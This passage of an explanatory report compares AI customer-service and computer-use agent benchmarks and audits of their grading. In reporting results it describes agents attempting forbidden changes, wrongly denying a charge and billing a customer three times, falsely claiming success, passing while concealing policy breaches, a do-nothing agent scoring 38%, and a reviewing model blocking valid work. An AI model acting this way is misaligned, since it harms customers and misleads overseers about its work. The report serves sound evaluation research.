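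| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13.4%) | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 (7.5%) | 415 | 54 |

In this table, Kimi-K3's 13.4% and Claude Opus 5's 47.53% are the shares of tasks each model passed in all 20 attempts. The paper reports 17.60% for Kimi-K3 because the researchers raised its observed pass rate for each task to the 20th power and averaged the results. They chose this method because it separates weak models better, but it gives some credit for a task passed 19 times out of 20 and tends to overestimate consistency, as explained in the section on τ-bench. When both models are counted by tasks passed in all 20 attempts, the gap between them is 34 percentage points rather than 30.

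#### Predictable and unpredictable failures

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1, but GPT-6 Astra is more consistent. It got the same result, pass or fail, in all 20 attempts on three quarters of the tasks. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, but its results were mixed on 408 of them, with a pass rate of about 55% on those tasks.

A company could use GPT-6 Astra unsupervised for the kinds of request it always handles correctly and send the rest to staff. This works only if the company can identify those kinds of request in advance, which the paper doesn't test. With Kimi-K3, staff would have to check nearly every request.

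GPT-6 Astra never passed 147 tasks, but Kimi-K3 passed at least 116 of those at least once, so most of them were possible. A more likely explanation for the failures is that GPT-6 Astra misreads certain rules in the same way every time. Such errors are easier to diagnose than random ones, and a company might be able to fix them with clearer instructions.

Li and colleagues estimate that Claude Opus 5's runs cost $3,206 in total, compared with $870 for GPT-5.4. The difference in pass@1 is within the margin of error, but Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 attempts on nearly twice as many tasks.

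Pass rates also varied by type of work. Claude Opus 5 passed 81% of the shop runs but only 50% of the hotel runs. Kimi-K3 did slightly better than Claude Opus 5 on the shop runs but much worse on the bank runs, where it scored 41% and Claude Opus 5 scored 71%.

#### Limits of the pass^20 figures

An agent that passes a task 20 times in a row may still fail it later. If its chance of success on each attempt were 90%, it would pass all 20 about 12% of the time. A failure rate of one in ten would be far too high for a bank that handles thousands of similar requests.

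Some failures may also come from outside the agent. ThinkingBox counts interrupted connections and other system errors as failed attempts. If 1% of attempts failed this way, a flawless agent would pass all 20 attempts on about 82% of tasks. A version of the benchmark described in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* reports these errors separately.

The simulated user also varies between attempts. Two models checked 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3% as containing an unsupported claim or a contradiction. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged replies, so the true rate may be lower. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 24% with GPT-5.2, which suggests that some agents lead the simulated user to make more errors than others do. The simulated user is otherwise easy to serve, because it is instructed to stay patient and never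 change its mind.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 187 separate tasks in the same sandbox, rewarding it only when a run passed. Its pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, higher than Kimi-K3's. They do not report pass^20 for the trained model, so it is unclear whether it also became more consistent.

### CRM-Agent-Bench: a separate contract for each task

CRM-Agent-Bench has 555 tasks in nine areas: retail, customer support, field service, IT service, payments, travel, customer onboarding, sales and marketing. Banerjee and colleagues revised the paper on 2 December 2026, and the figures below come from that version.

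ThinkingBox applies the same database comparison to every task, while CRM-Agent-Bench gives each task a contract, which lists the checks that apply to it. In one payments task, the customer asks to move $1,000 from an account that holds $180. After learning there isn't enough money, the customer says the amount should have been $50. The table shows this task's contract and how common each type of check is.

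| Type of check | Tasks that include it | Requirement in the transfer task |
|---|---|---|
| Required actions | 529 | Two validations and one transfer |
| Arguments | 493 | The transfer is for $50 |
| Order | 164 | The validations come before the transfer |
| Response | 402 | None |
| Target records | 180 | The accounts end with $130.00 and $2,500.75 |
| Forbidden actions | 107 | None |
| Forbidden arguments | 31 | No transfer of $1,000 |
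| Protected records | 45 | None |

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed this task. It looked up the balance, tried to validate the $1,000 transfer and got an insufficient-funds message. It told the customer, who corrected the amount to $50, and then validated and made the transfer. The contract didn't mention the balance lookup, but extra lookups are allowed unless a contract forbids them.

The checks on actions and order can catch an incorrect procedure even when the final balances are right. In a separate test, Banerjee and colleagues reversed the required order of steps in a $100 transfer, and the run failed although the final balances were correct.

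But the same checks can reject good work. An agent that saw the $180 balance could have told the customer immediately that $1,000 was too much, then validated and sent only the $50. The customer would get the same result, but the run would apparently fail because the contract requires two validations. Microsoft cites this risk as its reason for testing ThinkingBox's final records instead of a fixed sequence of calls.

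Missing actions were the most common primary cause of failure for all 16 systems, so the scores depend heavily on whether these checks are fair. Some of the missing actions clearly matter, even when the customer wouldn't notice them. In one run, GPT-5.5 took two payments, sent both receipts and awarded the right loyalty points, but never entered the payments in the audit log.

#### Similar totals, different systems

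The 16 systems passed between 64.32% and 83.60% of the tasks in the first round. The top eight were within three percentage points of each other. Costs in this table are for one pass through all 555 tasks and exclude the simulated user and the judge.

| System | All tasks | Cost | Retail | Customer support | Passed in all three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.6% | $16.12 | 91.6% | 63.2% | 78.2% |
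| Claude Opus 5 | 82.7% | $191.00 | 88.4% | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.3% | $72.41 | 86.3% | 61.6% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.3% | $92.62 | 81.1% | 60.0% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | $106.95 | 82.1% | 61.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.7% | $4.77 | 84.2% | 60.0% | 70.6% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 78.7% | Not given | 71.6% | 68.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% | $2.14 | 81.1% | 32.0% | 52.4% |

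Claude Opus 5 cost 40 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna and passed 11 more tasks. An extra $17 per completed task would be worth paying if each failure led to a wrong payment of several hundred dollars, but not if staff could correct the failure in a minute.

Every system did worse in customer support than overall. The average support score was 56%, about 21 percentage points below travel, the next hardest area. Muse Glimmer 30B ranked first in support but twelfth overall. Its support lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash was only six of 125 tasks, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 Nano scored 49 points lower in support than in retail, a gap too large to be due to chance, so its retail score is a poor guide to how well it would handle support.

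Systems that fail the same number of tasks can also fail different ones. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each failed 104 tasks, but only 34 of those tasks were common to all three.

Gemini 3.8 Flash led Claude Opus 5 by five tasks in the first round, a gap that could easily be due to chance. It came first again in two further rounds, which makes the lead more credible. It passed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but 30 of its verdicts changed between them.

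### What each benchmark counts as a violation

The two benchmarks would treat some of the same behavior differently:

| What the agent does | ThinkingBox | CRM-Agent-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a forbidden change that the software refuses | Passes if the final records are right | Fails if the contract forbids the attempt |
| Changes an unrelated record | Fails | Fails only if a check covers that change |
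| Skips a required step but leaves the right records | Passes | Fails if the contract requires the step |
| Gives the customer false information | Passes in most tasks | Fails if it breaks a response check |

In one CRM-Agent-Bench task, a customer claims to have permission to reschedule an appointment that belongs to someone else. Thirteen of the 16 systems tried to remove the appointment from the schedule. The software blocked every attempt, so the appointment stayed in place, but all 13 systems failed the task for trying. Twelve of them had passed the check on their replies.

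Failing these agents seems reasonable, because the same request could have done harm in a company with weaker software controls. But some of them may have been relying on the software to check ownership, and a company with dependable controls might not mind that.

On the 165 tasks that prohibit something, the systems respected every prohibition in 91.2% of runs but passed the whole contract in only 66.8%. Nearly three quarters of the failed runs broke no prohibition and failed for another reason, such as a missing action. The 91.2% partly depends on how the test presents its tools. On each turn, a router built on the tested model selects one group of tools for the agent. In 43% of the runs that Banerjee and colleagues checked for tool access, the agent never had access to a tool that its contract restricted.

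ThinkingBox is much stricter about unwanted changes than CRM-Agent-Bench, which names protected records in only 45 tasks. Of CRM-Agent-Bench's 555 contracts, 355 don't check the final records at all. To show the effect, Banerjee and colleagues added an unrequested $1 transfer between two accounts to an otherwise valid purchase. The run passed because the contract didn't cover those balances.

In a recorded run with a similar problem, the agent charged a customer $55 three times. The customer approved the second payment after the agent wrongly denied making the first, then asked only for a receipt before the agent charged the third. The contract accepted the run because it didn't limit the number of payments. ThinkingBox's comparison would reject both the extra transfer and the extra payment.

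### Why the scores don't form one ranking

Three models appear in both sets of results:

| Model | ThinkingBox pass@1 | CRM-Agent-Bench, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 82.0% |

All three scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower on ThinkingBox, but the gap doesn't measure how much harder ThinkingBox is, because the tasks, simulated users and harnesses all differ. ThinkingBox gives the agent all the tools for its domain at once, while CRM-Agent-Bench's router narrows the choice. A run can also pass one set of checks and fail the other, as the refused attempts and the $1 transfer show. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 83.6% is therefore not evidence that it would beat Claude Opus 5 on ThinkingBox, and Li and colleagues did not test it there.

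The figures for repeated runs are even less comparable, because passing a task three times is easier than passing it 20 times. Claude Opus 5 passed 73.5% of the CRM-Agent-Bench tasks in all three rounds. Its pass^3 on ThinkingBox could not be higher than its pass@1 of 66.5%, so it would score lower there even with the same number of attempts. The published results don't show how much of that gap comes from harder tasks and how much from stricter checks on the records.

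## 2025 to November 2026: audits of the grading

ThinkingBox and CRM-Agent-Bench can grade the same run in opposite ways, so a score depends partly on the verifier. A verifier can fail a good run (a false failure) or pass a bad one (a false pass). Since 2025, several researchers have rechecked tasks and recorded runs to see how often each error happens.

### Faulty tasks in τ-bench

Some false failures come from faults in the tasks themselves. The Princeton page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists wrong answer keys, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions as examples of the faults in the 24 airline tasks mentioned earlier. Princeton also offers a cleaned version with only the other 26 tasks.

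Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, found more faults in October 2026 while adapting a later version of the benchmark for Japanese. In airline task 44, the customer wants a flight of three hours or less, including layovers, but the answer key included one that takes 7.5 hours, so an agent could pass only by ignoring the limit. The customer's instructions also didn't make clear which payment method to use, so a good agent could fail by choosing a different card from the one in the key. Yano and colleagues corrected the expected actions and specified the payment method.

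They repaired six airline tasks and 12 of the 114 shop tasks in this way. They found these tasks by running every task three times with one strong model, GLM-5.2, and looking mainly at those it failed at least twice. This method can miss a task if GLM-5.2 happened to match its wrong answer key, which may be partly why they found fewer faults than Princeton lists.

GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28% of its runs on the six airline tasks before the repairs and 78% afterwards. The 78% comes from the Japanese version, but the change of language is unlikely to have raised the score, because the model scored about 10 percentage points lower in Japanese on the unaltered airline tasks.

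Yano and colleagues also criticize how τ-bench calculates its averages. If a model sends an empty reply or a badly formed tool call, the software treats this as a technical fault and retries up to three times. If the fault persists, it leaves the run out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with empty replies and still scored 93.3%. It scored 28.7% when such runs were counted as failures. The correction changed GPT-5.6 Sol's airline score by only two points, so it matters mostly for weak models.

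#### Policies with two defensible readings

A task can also be unfair even when its answer key is reasonable. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows cabin changes on any reservation. It doesn't say whether a customer may upgrade and then change the flight. An agent could use the policy to justify either allowing or refusing this, but the key accepts only one.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found that gaps of this kind affected seven of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. GPT-5 passed 32% of its runs on those seven tasks and 64.5% on the others. Results on the seven also varied more between repeated runs, which lowers pass^k. The shop policy also had two gaps, but they affected no tasks because the shop's tools reject a second change to the same order.

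τ³-bench revised all seven tasks by changing the customer's instructions or the expected actions, without changing the policy. Two of the tasks depend on the upgrade question. The revised answer key allows the two-step route in one and requires a refusal in the other. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both, along with any future task that raises the same question.

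### Passing without doing the job

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports testing τ-bench with an agent that ends every conversation immediately. The agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, slightly more than GPT-4o's 35% when the benchmark came out. The tasks it passed require no change to the database and no particular facts in the reply. Its pass^k is also 38% for every k, so it appears perfectly consistent. It passed only 6% of the retail tasks, where customers are more often entitled to what they ask for.

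Active agents can also pass undeservedly. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) checked the procedure behind successful τ-bench runs and concluded that 27% to 78% of the successes concealed a violation, counting both policy breaches and unfaithful statements to the customer. τ-bench doesn't check for most of these violations, so the figures don't measure how many customers got the wrong result.

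### 150 failed runs on websites and desktops

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues measured false failures in benchmarks where agents operate a browser or a desktop. They sampled 150 publicly released runs with a score of zero from five benchmarks, choosing runs from different agents and, for OSWorld, different applications. Each run's record included the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots.

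GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately reviewed every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 runs without seeing the models' answers. These were the 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they agreed. For the other 46 runs, the researchers accepted the models' shared verdict.

| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Verifier rejected good work | Broken task | Unclear | Wrongly failed |
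|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 5 (3.3%) | 15.3% |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the verifier rejected its answer. An AssistantBench agent looking for a place to eat ran into a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

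The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is 10% to 22%, and the rate may not apply to customer-service benchmarks. WorkArena is the closest of the five to customer service. Its agents use the business software ServiceNow, and programs check particular records and fields. It had no detected false failures in 24 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 14%.

The rate also depends on how good the agents are. Every agent fails a broken task, so broken tasks account for a larger share of failures as agents improve. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, they would account for 10% of the failures of an agent that fails 50% of the tasks, but 50% of the failures of an agent that fails 10%.

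#### What reviewers miss without screenshots

When the two models reviewed the runs again without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 now found 8 runs in which the verifier had rejected good work, down from 14, and Claude found 6, down from 10. Many of a benchmark's errors are therefore hard to find if it publishes only text logs.

Reviewers still disagreed about some runs when they had screenshots. Of the 104 runs that people also reviewed, Claude classified 7.7% as wrongly failed, while one of the human groups classified 20.2% that way. These runs were harder to judge than average because they included every run on which the models disagreed, but the gap shows that the 15.3% depends on the reviewers as well as the sample.

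#### Why the audit cannot find false passes

Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so they could not have found a bad run that passed, a limit they acknowledge. Their audit therefore shows that individual verdicts can be wrong, but not whether scores are too low overall. Suppose an agent passes 400 of 1,000 runs. If 10.7% of the 600 failures, or 64 runs, were good work, correcting them would raise the score from 40% to about 46%. But if 64 of the 400 passes, or 16%, were undeserved, the two kinds of error would cancel out and 40% would be right. With more false passes, 40% would be too high.

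### Model judges compared with the answer key

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, examined passed runs as well as failed ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini attempted 50 airline tasks and 40 shop tasks from τ²-bench, with 24 runs per task, or 2,160 in total. The benchmark's own program graded each run against the answer key, which Im calls native scoring. GPT-4.1 mini also served as a judge, grading the same runs from the conversation and tool calls without access to the answer key or the policy. Companies often grade live conversations this way because they have no answer key for them.

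Im had the judge grade each run twice, and it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it matched native scoring on only 56.2% of the runs. Both figures make the judge look more reliable than it was, because it passed about 96% of runs. A judge that passed 96% of runs at random would repeat its verdict about 92% of the time, and one that passed every run would match native scoring on 53.4%. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that native scoring failed.

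To find out which was right, Im and a colleague judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 120 runs, without seeing any of the automatic verdicts. When weighted to represent all 2,160 runs, their labels agreed with native scoring 82% of the time and with the judge 58% of the time. Native scoring wrongly failed the agent in 11.2% of all runs and wrongly passed it in 7.0%. These errors partly cancelled out, so the overall score was only about four percentage points too low.

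The human labels are uncertain too. The two labellers work for the same company, and before discussing their answers they disagreed on 16% of the runs. They agreed less often on whether the agent had complied with the policy, giving the same answer 65% of the time at first and 74% after clarifying their criteria. None of the four automatic methods in the main comparison did better on this question than assuming that every run complied.

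#### Forbidden changes to the database

In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent changed the database when it should have refused, for example by cancelling a reservation when the policy did not allow it. Such conversations can end politely, with a satisfied customer. For each grader, the table shows how many of these 11 runs it passed, and how many it failed out of the 55 runs that the labellers considered fully correct.

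| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule-based check | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

The judges in this table read the complete conversations. In the main test, which shortened long ones, GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11. Giving the policy to the weaker judges made almost no difference. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also failed most of the good runs, so it would be of little use to a company. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that model judges on τ²-bench also systematically missed runs in which the agent wrongly claimed success.

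#### The rule-based check

The rule-based check, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, uses no model. It compares whether the task required a database change with whether the agent made one.

| | Agent made a change | Agent made no change |
|---|---|---|
| Task called for a change | Pass | Fail: missed action |
| Task called for no change | Fail: forbidden change | Pass |

The check's perfect result on the 11 forbidden changes follows from how Im selected them. Im included a run only if the labellers judged the decision wrong and the agent had made a change that the key did not call for, and the check detects exactly that second condition. A fairer test is the full set of 53 runs in which the labellers thought the agent had mishandled changes to the records. The check caught 24 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy and 40 for native scoring. It would pass an agent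 that cancelled the wrong reservation when a cancellation was due, and in 25 of the 29 runs it missed, a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

The check also requires information about whether a change was due, which comes from the benchmark's answer key. Im suggests that a company could record this in advance for each type of request. That would work for a question about baggage allowances, which should never lead to a change, but not for Mia Li's cancellation in the section on τ-bench, where the right answer depended on how long ago she had booked. To grade that case, the company would have to program the 24-hour rule and apply it to her booking.

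#### Checking changes before they happen

Im also had a model review each change before the agent could make it. Without this review, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of the airline runs and 0.8% of the shop runs. The review did not reduce either rate by a statistically significant amount.

The reviewing model sometimes stopped legitimate work. In one shop run, it repeatedly rejected a valid change because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status began at character 950 of a tool's reply, but the software had passed on only the first 800 characters. As with the missing screenshots, the model lacked the evidence it needed, so a more capable model might have made the same mistake.

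### OSWorld-Pro: a verdict on every subgoal

Native scoring gives little information about where a run went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that the chipmaker Nvidia released in September 2026, grades the steps along the way. Agents work from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard on 305 desktop tasks, which the researchers divided into 2,814 subgoals. Each subgoal depends on earlier ones. One task, which has 13 subgoals, asks for a quarterly business review consisting of a spreadsheet, a report and a slide presentation.

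For every step, a judge records which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. A run passes if the agent completes all the feasible subgoals. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 77.7%.

These records can help developers decide what to fix. MiniMax M3 completed only 29% of the tasks. Its keyboard actions advanced a subgoal 78% of the time, but its clicks did so only 39% of the time, compared with 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Its developers would therefore do well to improve its clicking first. The records also show wasted steps in successful runs. Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal of one task but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions.

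#### The price of the extra detail

Annotators spent more than 5,000 hours on the labels that made this possible, each taking 5 to 20 hours per task. Wang and colleagues then used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for the published scores. Judging one run of every task costs about $250, or 82 cents per run. The researchers could use only GPT-5.6 models because the others they tried could not accept hundreds of screenshots in one request.

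GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the human labels on whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% for a second person. It was much less reliable at judging whether a step had made progress, scoring 74.7 to the second person's 94.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The figures for clicks and keystrokes depend on these progress judgments, so small differences between models in those figures mean little.

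Each task has about nine subgoals. If the judge grades each subgoal correctly 94.1% of the time and its errors are independent, it would grade all of them correctly in only about 57% of runs. Wang and colleagues compare the judge with people on the share of subgoals completed, but not on whether the whole task passed, so the accuracy of the headline scores is uncertain.

GPT-5.6 Sol also graded its own runs. It ranked four other models above itself by completed tasks, which Wang and colleagues find reassuring. But by the share of subgoals completed, the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places. They may have earned those places, but only human labels for those runs could rule out favoritism.

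### Work with no exact answer

The last subgoal of the business-review task is to give all the slides consistent styling and branding. Many designs would satisfy it, so a program that compared the slides with a single reference answer would reject most good work. An edited photograph, such as the picture of Leo as an astronaut, raises the same problem. This is the reason to use a mixed verifier such as TOBench's, which has a vision-language model judge the appearance of finished work.

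Photographs that customers send as evidence seldom need such a judge. Task writers can decide in advance that a floor plan shows 27 chairs, and a program can then check whether the agent's budget uses that number.

Im's results are weak evidence against using judges to grade slides. Im's judge had to work out whether a cancellation was allowed, which depended on a booking record and a policy, whereas a judge can see overlapping text in the slide itself if it receives a rendered image. Im's smaller judges were far too lenient and the judge in MM-ToolSandBox was too strict, so no standard correction will work. Each benchmark's builders still have to compare their own judge's grades with human grades, on runs that the judge passed as well as runs that it failed.
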